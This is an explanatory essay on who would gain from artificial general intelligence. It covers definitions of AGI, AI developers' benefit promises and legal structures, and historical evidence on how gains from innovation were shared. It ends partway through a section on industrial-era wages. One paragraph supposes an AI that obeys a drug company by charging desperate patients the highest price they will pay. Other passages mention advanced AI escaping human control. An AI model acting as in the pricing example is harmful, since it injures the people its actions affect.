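# Who would benefit from artificial general intelligence, and would human gains be its aim or a by-product?

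## What would it mean for AGI to serve someone's benefit?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means, roughly, AI able to do most or all of the intellectual work that people do. Unlike a chess program or a spam filter, which handles one kind of task, an AGI could move from tax law to chemistry to planning a warehouse, as a capable person can with training. Several companies are trying to build AGI, and they say that everyone will gain. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, says its mission is to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, restated that mission in *Our principles* (2026) without saying what counts as AGI. Critics answer that companies build AGI for profit or power, so any benefit to the rest of the world is a side effect that could stop.

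Both sides use "benefit" loosely. Any benefit needs a beneficiary, and a lasting one also needs a reason to continue, but the usual definitions of AGI specify neither.

### Definitions of AGI

Mark Gubrud first used the term "artificial general intelligence" in 1997, in an article on military technology. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, coined it again in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's work. The definition now most influential in business and politics is from OpenAI's 2018 Charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

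*Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper usually called "Levels of AGI", describes the practical merits of OpenAI's wording. It considers what a machine can do rather than how the machine does it, and it allows progress to be measured in money. But a system might be able to do a job and still create no economic value, because the law forbids its use or customers refuse it. The wording is also vague. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that OpenAI leaves open which tasks qualify and what "most" means.

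A second approach compares the machine with a human mind. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) count a system as AGI once it matches a well-educated adult in the range of mental tasks it can do and how well it does them. They take ten broad abilities, including reasoning, working memory and visual processing, from a standard psychological model of human intelligence and weight each at 10 per cent. A system that scores 100 per cent is AGI. They leave out economic value because, they argue, a narrow technology such as the iPhone can earn billions without being intelligent. They use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for a machine that does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. On their definition, AGI could therefore arrive while there was still a market for human labour.

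Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind use a scale rather than a single threshold for AGI. They grade systems by how many kinds of task they can do and how well they do them compared with skilled adults. A "Competent AGI" does at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. They judge OpenAI's threshold to be closer to their "Exceptional" level, the 99th percentile. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a later DeepMind team (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposed testing ten mental faculties against a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, a much less demanding comparison group than skilled adults.

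These differences affect whether current systems count as AGI. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that they do, because they beat a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks, against five families of definition. Only a definition based on task performance supported the claim. The economic definition gave no verdict because there was too little evidence that the systems were replacing labour. This is one author's scoring, and nobody has yet repeated it. Regardless of the scores, whoever sets the definition determines when a company can announce that AGI has arrived, and company valuations, regulation and contracts may all depend on that announcement. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly considered a definition based on $100 billion in profit. A company's stake in its own definition doesn't make the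 definition wrong, but it does make it a poor public standard, as a safety rule would be if the regulated firm wrote it.

### Vallor's objection

The economic definition has also drawn a moral objection. In her 2024 essay *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, the philosopher Shannon Vallor calls it a "bait-and-switch". She argues that researchers had for decades used AGI to mean a machine equal to a human mind, and that OpenAI replaced this with a machine that outperforms people at paid tasks. On her account, the new definition excludes intelligent behaviour that has no market price, such as playing with your child. Vallor fears it will harm people's understanding of themselves, because if intelligence means whatever markets will buy, a person who produces less than the machine looks like an inferior machine.

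Her historical account is shaky, because the economic strand is about as old as the term. Gubrud's 1997 definition already depended on whether AI could take the place of human intelligence in industrial and military operations. *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) also notes close parallels between OpenAI's wording and Nils Nilsson's 2005 proposal.

The main point still holds. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) also treats OpenAI's definition as a value judgement, because the definition assumes that other kinds of work are worth less, and Morris and colleagues doubt that prices fully capture the value of artistic creativity or emotional intelligence. A defender of OpenAI could reply that the company needed a marker for upheaval in the labour market, not a theory of the mind, and that paid work is the right thing to count for this purpose. That seems fair, as long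 as nobody treats the marker as a measure of human worth or benefit. It excludes unpaid work that does people a great deal of good, such as a daughter nursing her father at home.

Vallor also denies that being human is a matter of completing tasks at all, paid or unpaid, so a better choice of tasks would not answer her objection. Hendrycks and colleagues avoid the objection about prices because they test for musical judgement and the ability to work out what other people are thinking, but they still test these abilities as tasks.

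### Who could gain

Knowing that a system passes all of these tests would not tell us who is better off. OpenAI's Charter defines AGI separately from its commitment that AGI should benefit everyone. A machine that outperformed humans at most paid work and enriched only its owners would still meet the definition. The cognitive definitions don't specify who benefits either.

If an AI system could do the work of a whole pharmaceutical laboratory, its owners might profit, and its users and the patients who take the drugs it designs might get better treatment. It might make chemists' work more valuable, or it might replace them. The company's home state could collect taxes and might gain an advantage over rival states. People who lack access because they are poor or because their government has no agreement with the company might get the drugs years later at a low price, or they might get nothing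 and see their own country's drug industry fail. Future generations would inherit the knowledge and any damage. The system itself could also benefit if its own life can go well or badly, which is an open question. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) notes that recent work in welfare economics counts AI systems as "possible welfare subjects" in this sense.

The same person can be in several of these positions at once. A chemist who loses her job may also need the drug and hold shares in the company through her pension. It also matters what people receive. In one statement of its aims, OpenAI says it wants the benefits of AGI, access to it and its governance to be widely and fairly shared, but a person can have one of these without the others. A patient can benefit from a drug without having access to the system that designed it, and a user with full access may have no say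 in how the company runs it.

In economics, *capital* is what people own and use to produce other things, such as factories, chips and software, along with the money that buys them. Its owners draw income from it. The *labour share* is the part of national income that goes to people for their work, and it can fall while total pay rises. If wages go from 60 of a national income of 100 to 90 of an income of 300, total pay rises by half while the labour share falls from 60 to 30 per cent.

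*Consumer surplus* is the difference between what a good is worth to its users and what they pay for it. A patient who would have paid $500 for a drug that costs $50 gains $450. *Spillover* is the part of an innovation's value that goes to anyone other than the innovator. It includes the patient's $450 and the gain to neighbours who don't buy the drug but no longer catch the disease. These measures show only the size of a gain, which can be enormous even if no one intended it or is obliged to let it continue.

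### Intended, incidental and secured benefits

An *intended benefit* is a gain to people that a system's builders or operators are aiming for. An *incidental benefit*, or by-product, comes from the pursuit of some other aim, and the provider would drop it if it stopped serving that aim. A *secured benefit* is one that its recipients can enforce through law, ownership, votes or bargaining power, whatever the provider's motive.

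A company might sell a daily drug that keeps people with a chronic illness alive, with the aim of earning revenue. If it could earn more by making another product in the same factory, it would switch, and the patients would have to find another supplier. However much the drug helped them, their benefit would be a by-product of the company's pursuit of revenue.

If a charity gives the same drug away, the patients' health is its aim, so helping them will always serve that aim for as long as the charity keeps it. But the aim can change if the trustees decide that a different disease deserves the money, and donations can run out even if the aim stays the same.

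In a third country, a statute entitles every patient to the drug and lets patients sue the health service if it withholds supplies. The gain passes the test because even a minister who cares nothing for patients must provide the drug. How secure the gain is still depends on the courts, the budget and whether the legislature repeals the statute.

The labels overlap, because "intended" and "incidental" describe the provider's motive while "secured" describes the recipient's position. The health service in the third country very likely buys its pills from the company in the first, in which case the patient's benefit is both secured and incidental to the company's aim.

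A benefit can be large even when it is a by-product. A company pursuing profit may keep millions of people alive while a charity reaches one town. Adam Smith's butcher, who supplies dinner out of regard for his own income, is the classic example of someone who benefits others as a by-product. Such a gain can be very dependable as long as the provider needs paying customers, and if one seller gives up, a competitor may step in. But if the provider finds a better use for its factory, or no longer has to please these particular people, nothing else keeps the supply going.

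Good intentions can also fail to help people. The charity might ship a drug that needs refrigeration to a district without reliable electricity. Or its free supply might put the local pharmacy out of business a year before the grant ends, leaving patients worse off than if the charity had never come.

Real organisations have mixed motives. Many people at the drug company may care deeply about patients, and the charity's director may enjoy the prestige. The test still works fairly well, because it depends on what an organisation would do when its aims diverge, rather than on how sincere its staff are. But the aims may not diverge for years, and until they do there is little evidence of what the organisation would choose.

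### Aligned AI, beneficial AI and the market

AI adds a complication because the system may have something like aims of its own. In a series of posts, Cullen O'Keefe (2020), then at OpenAI, used "AI Benefits" to mean uses of AI that are good for humanity. *AI Benefits Post 2* distinguishes beneficial AI from *aligned* AI, which in the common sense of the word does what its principal (the person or organisation it acts for) wants.

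Iason Gabriel of DeepMind lists six meanings of "aligned". An AI might follow its principal's instructions, the intentions behind them, the preferences that the principal's behaviour reveals, or the preferences the principal would have if rational and informed. It might also serve the principal's real interests, or do what it morally ought to do. The first five all concern one principal. Suppose a drug company tells its AI to get as much revenue as possible from a daily pill, and the AI finds the price that desperate patients will still pay. The AI has done exactly what the company wanted, and many patients are worse off. So an AI can be aligned in most of these senses and still harm nearly everyone except its principal. Conversely, an imperfectly aligned system might still do people good.

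O'Keefe holds that alignment in the sixth sense is beneficial by definition. That is true if morality consists in doing good to as many people as possible. But someone who thinks that property rights or promises come first could build an AI that does what it morally ought to by that standard and leaves most people no better off.

Besides well-being, O'Keefe considers fair distribution, respect for people's autonomy, democratic decisions where possible, and modesty in predicting how a plan will affect something as complicated as the world economy. One reader objected to the democratic part, arguing that a superintelligent AI would know what everyone wants, so voting could only add noise. O'Keefe replied that he would be sceptical of any undemocratic order after such an AI arrived, and that people should probably keep authority over AGI for some considerable time. The reader assumes that the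 AI would both know what people want and care about it. Votes matter most when the AI doesn't care, because they give people a decision to enforce.

The series also sets aside whatever good the market would supply anyway. O'Keefe expects firms to hunt hard for profitable ways to be useful, and he wants to know what a well-meaning developer could add. He sees three places where firms fall short:

- Some benefits spread to people who never pay for them. Using AI against climate change is his example.
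- Firms follow willingness to pay, so a minor comfort for the rich can attract more investment than a cure for the poor.
- Buyers sometimes undervalue what would help them.

It is the motive that counts for him, and not the legal form, so a profit-making company can provide non-market benefits too.

In an early version of his argument, O'Keefe suggested that markets would, by definition, generally not provide AI Benefits. A reader pointed out that this couldn't be right if the phrase meant good things from AI, and that markets, which are much larger and more efficient than philanthropy, might produce the vast majority of the good. O'Keefe accepted the correction and narrowed his wording. The objection is strong, but his project survives it, because a donor deciding where to put the next million dollars should look for gaps in what markets provide, even if those gaps are a small part of the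 whole. The reader's point matters more for the question of how humanity as a whole will fare. If most of the good comes through markets, then most of it is incidental, and how well humanity fares depends heavily on how reliable incidental benefits are.

O'Keefe largely took market incentives as given because he was writing about what benefactors can do on their own. In reply to a comment, he said he may have mainly had in mind very profitable AI short of AGI. The assumption is harder to accept for AGI, because firms serve people who can pay, and most people get their money from work.

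## What have AI developers promised, and what holds them to it?

If most of the good from AGI comes through markets, a lot depends on what developers do when profit and public benefit diverge. Two leading developers have built legal structures around their promises of public benefit, but developers' commitments differ greatly in force. Some are *statements*, which a company can withdraw without breaking any law. Others are *discretionary powers*, which allow a board or group of trustees to act for the public but don't require it. A few are *enforceable duties*, which somebody can go to court to uphold. Only an enforceable duty makes a benefit secure, and it matters who can enforce it.

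### What the developers say AGI is for

In June 2026 OpenAI published a plan by Sam Altman and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, compare AI with electricity reaching a rural American town in the 1920s. The benefits arrived unevenly, but pumps and refrigerators took over some of the hardest daily work, and people went on to find many other uses for the power. The plan has three goals:

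- Build an automated AI researcher. Altman and Pachocki think AI systems may be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028.
- Accelerate the economy through faster science and higher productivity, while working to see that the gains are widely shared.
- Give everyone on Earth a personal AGI to use as they choose.

They want the automated researcher partly for safety. They expect AI doing AI research to set the pace of progress within a few years, and they think their own researchers will need its help to keep powerful systems aligned. They don't want to automate everything, because they say doing so would be unfulfilling and dangerous, and they see a lasting role for people in deciding what is worth doing.

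Taken at their word, Altman and Pachocki intend people to benefit from AGI. But they say everyone should have "an opportunity for a meaningful share" in the new prosperity, which is weaker than saying everyone should have a share. Their promise of a personal AGI is likewise only a promise of access.

On 30 November 2026 OpenAI followed the plan with an essay on keeping people in control. Mint reported that the company proposed limits on how much more intelligent than people AI may become, and that these limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. Developers would also have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each new capability threshold. Altman supports the limits because he thinks people may be unable to control a system far beyond their understanding, even if its builders have aligned it perfectly. He admitted that the position didn't come naturally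 to him.

The most detailed account of the hoped-for benefits is *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), an essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. He imagines AI systems that amount to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and suggests they could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. The essay also covers mental health, poverty, government and the meaning of work. Amodei is fairly sure that AI could help cure most diseases, but much less sure that it would reduce inequality or strengthen democracy, because those outcomes depend on what people and institutions choose to do.

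In 2025, Google DeepMind researchers described a more modest set of benefits: faster and more accurate medical diagnosis, teaching tailored to each pupil, and small organisations able to tackle problems that previously only large, well-funded ones could.

None of these promises is binding. Altman says OpenAI may revise its principles and promises only to be open about when, how and why they change. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) compares those principles with the company's 2018 Charter and finds that they deal less with a future AGI and more with present worries. The Charter made one unusually concrete promise, that if another careful, value-aligned project came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. The 2026 principles omit this promise, and Altman writes only that he expects OpenAI will at times need to collaborate with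 governments and other AGI projects.

Google also changed its statements in February 2025, when it dropped a pledge not to design AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, which has no public-benefit structure, so its list of benefits is only a statement.

### OpenAI from charity to public benefit corporation

OpenAI has tried harder than most companies to make its mission legally binding, and has twice changed how it does this. Its founders set it up in 2015 as a nonprofit, which meant it had no owners to pay but also couldn't sell shares to raise the billions of dollars that training large AI systems would cost.

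In 2019 OpenAI therefore created a business under the nonprofit's control and capped investors' returns. First-round investors could receive at most 100 times their investment, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. Someone who invested $10 million could receive up to $1 billion, so if AGI made that stake worth $50 billion, the other $49 billion would go to the nonprofit. The cap was meant for a case in which AGI produced unprecedented profits, most of which would have gone to the nonprofit, whose legal purpose was to benefit humanity. It would hardly have mattered if OpenAI had become an ordinary successful company.

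OpenAI removed the cap when it restructured in October 2025. Taylor (2025), the chair of OpenAI's board, announced the new structure in *Built to benefit everyone*. The business became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC, and the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, which controls the business and owns a stake then worth about $130 billion. The Foundation will receive more shares if the company's value passes a set milestone.

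Taylor argues that the change gives the nonprofit "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". That is a real advantage, because the old nonprofit had very little money and might have waited decades for the cap to pay out. But with about a quarter of the company, the Foundation now receives about a quarter of any further rise in its value, whereas under the cap it would have received nearly all of the value beyond a certain point. So the new arrangement is better for the Foundation if OpenAI does moderately well, and probably much worse if OpenAI succeeds on the scale its leaders predict.

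### What the directors owe, and to whom

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, and both companies are registered in Delaware. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that this form lets directors pursue shareholders' financial interests together with the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects and a specific public benefit named in the company's founding certificate. Anthropic's is to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity."

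Delaware law requires the directors of a public benefit corporation to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects and its stated public benefit, but doesn't say how much weight each should get. Suppose a board is deciding whether to spend $1 billion a year on free AI for clinics in poor countries. A court will uphold either choice if the directors are informed, have no personal stake in the outcome and choose something a person of sound judgement could approve. The law therefore protects a board that funds the clinics from shareholders who complain about lost profit, but does very little to make an unwilling board fund them.

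The clinics cannot sue either, and neither can the rest of humanity, the supposed beneficiary. Under the same law, directors do not owe people a duty just because those people have an interest in the public benefit. Only shareholders can bring a case to enforce the balancing rule, and they must together hold at least 2 per cent of the shares or, in a company listed on a national stock exchange, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less.

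OpenAI has a further check because its controlling shareholder is a charity, and state attorneys general police charities. The attorneys general of California and Delaware negotiated with OpenAI for nearly a year before its 2025 restructuring, and Taylor says the company made several changes as a result. Under the conditions Delaware published, the Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, who must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, on questions of safety and security. That duty is probably the strongest any AGI developer has accepted, and a public official can enforce it. But it concerns avoiding harm and doesn't require OpenAI to share its gains with anyone.

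The Foundation otherwise has discretion over how it uses its control of the company. Its board can replace company directors who neglect the mission, but nobody can make it do so. When the new structure began, almost all of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so they would have had to decide to remove themselves. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who once worked at OpenAI, to its board. He may well make the board more independent, though that would depend on him and his colleagues rather than on any rule.

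### What the Foundation has paid out

The Foundation holds the assets behind OpenAI's promise to humanity. Its first tax filing since the restructuring shows that it began 2025 with about $14 million, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). It ended the year with about $140.2 billion in OpenAI equity and rights to further shares worth $26.8 billion. That made it the largest charity in the United States by assets, ahead of Harvard University and the Gates Foundation.

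In the same year, the Foundation gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations, or roughly 25 cents for every $1,000 of its year-end assets. The comparison is a little unfair, since the Foundation received its stake only in late October and can't hand out shares in an unlisted company as easily as cash. Grants have grown since. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reported in December, in *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构*, that the Foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over the previous eight months and paid out several hundred million, though it gave no clear source for these figures.

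When Taylor announced the restructuring, he said the Foundation would begin by committing $25 billion to curing diseases and to "AI resilience", meaning protection against AI's risks. He set no deadline. If the reported $1 billion is right, the Foundation has so far approved about 4 per cent of the $25 billion.

The OpenAI Foundation isn't legally a private foundation, so it is exempt from the American rule that generally requires private foundations to pay out about 5 per cent of their investment assets each year. That would be more than $8 billion a year on assets of $167 billion. Charity law does require the foundation to use its assets for charitable purposes, and an attorney general could act if its directors tried to take them for themselves. But the directors choose when to spend the money and on whom, and patients who hope the $25 billion will lead to a cure have no claim on it.

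### The Microsoft contract and Musk's suit

OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, its largest early investor, once contained another safeguard. Microsoft's licence covered OpenAI's technology only up to AGI, and OpenAI's nonprofit board would decide when the company had reached it. This was meant to keep an ordinary company from acquiring commercial rights over the most powerful systems.

The reported $100 billion definition of AGI belonged to this contract. In December 2024 The Information wrote that the two companies had privately agreed to count OpenAI as having reached AGI once it had systems capable of producing the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors. On that definition, a machine could outperform every scientist alive and still not be AGI if it could not earn enough. The exclusion was meant to protect the mission, but it would have taken effect only once those investors had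 their full return in prospect.

OpenAI and Microsoft replaced this arrangement in October 2025. An independent panel of experts must now verify any announcement by OpenAI that it has reached AGI. This makes the definition more credible, because neither company can settle the matter in its own favour. But Microsoft also obtained rights to OpenAI's models until 2032, including models built after AGI, which means much less now depends on the definition.

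Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it money in its early years, tried to enforce its original promise in court. He argued that Altman and others had taken his donations for a nonprofit and used them to build a business. The court dismissed his suit because he had brought it too late, without deciding whether the founding promise had ever bound OpenAI. The case also shows that enforcing such a promise depends heavily on someone with legal standing suing in time. Musk had money, a direct connection to the promise and a rival AI company, and most people who might gain from AGI have none of these.

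### Anthropic's trust, fund and pledges

Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust rather than a controlling charity. It describes the trust as an independent body of five trustees with experience in fields such as AI safety, national security and public policy. The trustees hold a special class of shares, Class T, that lets them elect and remove some of the company's directors, and the number they can elect has grown on a set schedule. Anthropic designed the arrangement so that the trustees would have no financial interest in the company. When it appointed the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to the trust, Anthropic explained that the trustees also advise its leaders on how to increase the benefits of AI and reduce its risks.

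The right to choose directors is valuable because directors hire and fire the chief executive. The trustees can use their discretion to appoint people who care about humanity's benefit, but they can't order those people to provide any particular benefit. Anthropic also disclosed in 2023 that a sufficiently large supermajority of stockholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

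In *Investing in the public benefit* (October 2026), Anthropic committed 5 per cent of its shares, subject to stockholder approval, to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. The board may add another 2 per cent each time the company's value rises by 50 per cent above a set baseline. Anthropic says the fund could make large donations to charities and direct payments to particular groups of people, and it gives AI's effect on workers as an example of a problem that may need bolder measures.

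The fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns. Anthropic chose this form over a tax-exempt charity so that it could move between different kinds of giving. It has ruled out using the shares for lobbying or political donations. A charity would have to keep its assets in charitable use, and a state official could step in if it didn't. But unless the fund's own terms forbid it, a later Anthropic board with other priorities could slow or redirect the giving. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth is more firmly committed to the public, even though its directors are under little pressure to spend it quickly.

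Anthropic's founders have also pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. The New Indian Express reports in *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* that about half the staff take part in a scheme under which Anthropic matches the shares they pledge to donate. Anthropic says the fund and the pledges together come to roughly 20 per cent of its shares. Once a founder has transferred shares to a charity, the charity owns them. Until then, the charity can enforce the pledge only if the founder has signed a binding agreement.

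### The share listings

Both companies have moved towards selling shares to the public. Anthropic (2026) submitted a confidential draft filing to the US securities regulator on 1 June, and its shares began trading on the Nasdaq in November. The sale raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). OpenAI also filed confidentially in June 2026 and gave no date for a listing, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Financials Leaked Ahead Of IPO?*.

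A listing brings in shareholders who may care only about the share price. Amodei addressed this on the first day of trading, saying that the company would take as long as necessary to be confident its systems were safe, and that it "will not bend to either business or political pressure" (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). This assurance is only a statement. He argued that a stronger financial position would make it easier to keep, which is plausible for now, since a company with $80 billion in new money doesn't need to please the next investor.

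The listing also made it easier for shareholders to sue over how Anthropic's directors balance profit and public benefit. Before it, a shareholder needed 2 per cent of the company to sue, a stake worth $40 billion at the market value of about $2 trillion after the first day of trading. Now $2 million worth of shares is enough. A pension fund or a small group of wealthy critics could bring a case, although they would still face a court that gives directors wide latitude.

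### Whose interests the promises serve

Critics doubt that better legal structures would solve the problem, because they think talk of benefiting humanity conceals private interests. Müller and Spielkamp make a version of this argument in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, written for AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates the social effects of automated systems. They take long-term risks seriously, but object that speculation about AGI draws attention and money away from harms that companies could be held accountable for today, such as discrimination by algorithms, the working conditions of people who train AI, and the water and energy that data centres consume.

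They also explain why focusing on the distant future suits a company. Profits are safe if advanced AI stays under control, and no longer matter if it escapes control and kills everyone. Either way, worrying about the distant future costs the company nothing in the near term, whereas a rule about discrimination or water use would cost it money. And a company that treats AGI as inevitable never has to ask whether people want it. OpenAI's mission to ensure that AGI benefits everyone, for example, presupposes that somebody will build it.

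The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres go further in *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024), which traces the pursuit of AGI to a group of linked movements, including transhumanism and longtermism, and those movements to twentieth-century eugenics. On their account, the promise of a utopia for all humanity helps wealthy people gather power while avoiding accountability. They also argue, independently of this history, that nobody can show AGI is safe, because engineers test a product against its intended use and a machine meant to do everything has no specific use to test. They would rather developers built systems for defined tasks.

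Developers have accepted part of this criticism. Altman has written that OpenAI deserves "an enormous amount of scrutiny", and that AI laboratories shouldn't make the key decisions about AI alone. OpenAI has said that no company or oligopoly should control the economy. Its April 2026 policy paper, which The Decoder reported on, named OpenAI itself among the firms in which the gains might concentrate. Altman and Pachocki also want an international body that could slow the most advanced development when necessary, which answers the claim that AGI is inevitable.

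These replies show that OpenAI's leaders understand the objection, but they don't give anyone outside OpenAI power over the company. The limits on intelligence that OpenAI proposed in November would be a better answer to Müller and Spielkamp, because a binding limit would restrict what the company could sell. So far it is only a proposal, and OpenAI would like it to apply to its competitors too. That is reasonable, since a company that slowed down alone might lose customers to a less careful one, but it also means that the promise won't restrict what OpenAI sells until governments act.

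Promises that would have been expensive to keep are the best evidence of the developers' aims. OpenAI promised to cap profits, then removed the cap when it wanted more capital. But its leaders left the Foundation with a stake worth well over $100 billion, and Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away most of their fortunes. Gebru and Torres's genealogy matters less than their other points, because an idea with objectionable origins can still lead to a cure for cancer.

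### Whether intelligence is what is missing

Another criticism is that AGI might not deliver what developers promise, even if their intentions are good. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, a draft chapter for a book on AI ethics, examines the claim that the world should accept more climate damage now in order to build a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any person) that would repair it. The chapter mainly argues that a useful superintelligence is neither near nor certain. Intelligence has many dimensions, as the different abilities of bats and chimpanzees show, so skill in one area needn't carry over to another. A machine with every possible ability might need too much time and computing power to help with an urgent problem, while a more limited one might lack the ability the problem requires.

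The chapter's argument about timing is dated because it relies on literature up to 2024 about the failings of AI systems, which have improved a great deal since. The chapter also argues, more briefly, a point that doesn't depend on the state of the technology. Problems such as hunger and climate change persist partly because solving them would require huge numbers of people and organisations to act against their own short-term interests. A solution has to be both effective and morally acceptable to those people, and there may be no such solution for a superintelligence to find.

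Amodei had considered a similar objection in *Machines of Loving Grace*, where he lists several things that could limit how much extra intelligence helps with a given task: slow experiments, missing data, the laws of physics, and people's laws, habits and unwillingness to change. He expects very capable AI to find ways around some of these over the years, for example by designing faster experiments. Altman and Pachocki concede the political point more directly, writing that faster technical progress makes public coordination more important.

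The two sides are closer than their language suggests, and the answer differs from one promised benefit to the next. Amodei's father died of a disease that later became curable, and faster science might have saved him. Similarly, nobody today knows how to cure Alzheimer's disease at any price. Tuberculosis, by contrast, has been curable since the middle of the twentieth century, yet it still kills more than a million people a year, most of them in poor countries. A more capable AI might invent a shorter or cheaper treatment, which would help. But somebody would still have to pay for it and get it to patients who have little money, and none of the promises made so far obliges a developer to do that.

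## Who gained from earlier technologies, and was that the aim?

Most people who gained from earlier technologies had not been promised any benefit. The owners of cotton mills, railways and power stations mainly wanted to make money, and much of the world grew richer as a by-product. That history is the best available evidence of how far people can depend on such gains.

### Smith's butcher

Adam Smith, in *An Inquiry into the Nature and Causes of the Wealth of Nations* (1776), gave the standard explanation. People in a commercial society need help from far more strangers than they could ever befriend, so they offer each stranger something in return. In the chapter *Of the Principle which gives Occasion to the Division of Labour*, Smith writes that we appeal "not to their humanity but to their self-love". He thinks the same holds for the economy as a whole, where the division of labour leads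 to a "general opulence" that nobody foresaw or intended. In the passage on the invisible hand, he adds that he had never known much good to come from people who claimed to trade for the public good.

By Smith's own account, the argument only works if the butcher needs his customers' money and the customers have some. Another chapter, *Of the Natural and Market Price of Commodities*, distinguishes wanting a thing from "effectual demand", which means being willing and able to pay what it costs to bring the thing to market. A very poor man might like a coach and six horses, but no coachmaker will build him one. It doesn't matter to the seller where the money came from. Smith's beggar lives on charity, but he buys food with the coins people give him, like any other customer.

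For customers to gain much, the butcher must also have competitors. Smith says a monopolist charges the most that buyers will pay, while competition pushes the price down to the least that sellers can accept and stay in business. Suppose a joint of beef costs a butcher £8, including a living for himself, and a family would pay up to £20 for it. With several butchers in the street, the price settles near £8 and the family keeps most of the £12 difference. A lone butcher who knows his customers well can charge nearly £20, so the family gains almost nothing from the purchase, even though he is no greedier than the others.

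### How much innovators kept

In his 2004 paper *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, the American economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators in the United States had kept about 2.2 per cent of the value of their innovations. Schumpeterian profits are those a firm earns above the normal return on capital because it has a better product or a cheaper method than its rivals.

Nordhaus reached this figure using a model in which an innovation lowers the cost of production and the innovator keeps part of the saving as profit. That part shrinks as rivals copy the idea and patents run out. He fitted the model to data on productivity and profits in American non-farm business from 1948 to 2001. In the best fit, innovators kept about 7 per cent of the saving at first and lost roughly a fifth of their advantage each year.

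On those numbers, an innovation that saves $100 million a year earns its inventor $7 million in the first year, $5.6 million in the second and $4.5 million in the third. After ten years the inventor has collected about $31 million out of $1 billion in savings. Most of the rest has gone to buyers through lower prices, and the inventor's share keeps shrinking for as long as the saving lasts.

The estimate is an average for one country, and the data end before the smartphone and the rise of today's largest technology companies, which may be harder to copy. It also treats productivity growth in general as innovation, including improvements nobody could have owned, which probably lowers the innovators' share. But even if innovators had kept ten times as much, more than three-quarters of the value would still have been spillover.

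More importantly, Nordhaus's figure doesn't show how the other 98 per cent was divided. A rich family that flies every month gains more from cheaper air travel than a poor family that never flies. A weaver who loses her trade to a power loom can buy cheaper cloth, but the estimate doesn't subtract her lost livelihood from those savings. Because the figure is an average over half a century, it also doesn't show how long people waited for the gains.

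### Engels' pause

British workers may have waited decades to gain much from industrialisation. Friedrich Engels wrote in 1845 that industrialists were growing rich on the misery of wage earners. *Engels’ pause* (Allen, 2009) checks this claim by comparing output per worker with the real wage, which is pay adjusted for the cost of living. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46 per cent and the real wage by only 12 per cent. Over the next 60 years, the real wage grew faster than output per worker, rising by 123 per cent compared with 90 per cent.

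Allen thinks the pause in wage growth was part of how the economy grew. The new machines made capital scarcer relative to demand, so the rate of profit roughly doubled, from about 10 per cent in the late eighteenth century to over 20 per cent by the middle of the nineteenth. In his model, only property owners save, so their higher profits paid for the mills and railways that the new technology required. Once there was enough capital, wages began to rise with productivity. If he is right, workers eventually gained from investments their employers had made for profit, but most people who were adults in 1800 died before those gains arrived.

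Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, disputes both the figures and the account. He revises the growth in output per worker to 39 per cent and, using Allen's own cost-of-living index, finds that real wages rose by 18 per cent. Humphries and Weisdorf find wage growth of 35 per cent over the same 60 years, and Clark finds 46.5 per cent. Clark's figure implies that there was no pause, but neither Allen nor Crafts finds his wage series convincing.

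Crafts's main objection concerns the labour share. Workers' living standards depend on their wages relative to the prices of what they buy, but measuring their share of national income requires comparing wages with the prices of what they produce. These prices diverged in this period because British workers produced a great deal of cotton cloth, which was quickly becoming cheaper, and spent much of their pay on food, which wasn't. With better price data than Allen had, Crafts estimates that the labour share rose slightly, from 55.8 per cent in 1800 to 60.2 per cent in 1860. Allen's figures show it falling to 44.4 per cent. Crafts agrees that profits took a growing share of national income, but he finds that this share came from landlords.

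Foreign customers also received a good part of the benefit of cheap British cloth, because the quantity of imports that Britain could buy with a given quantity of exports fell by more than 40 per cent between 1801 and 1840.

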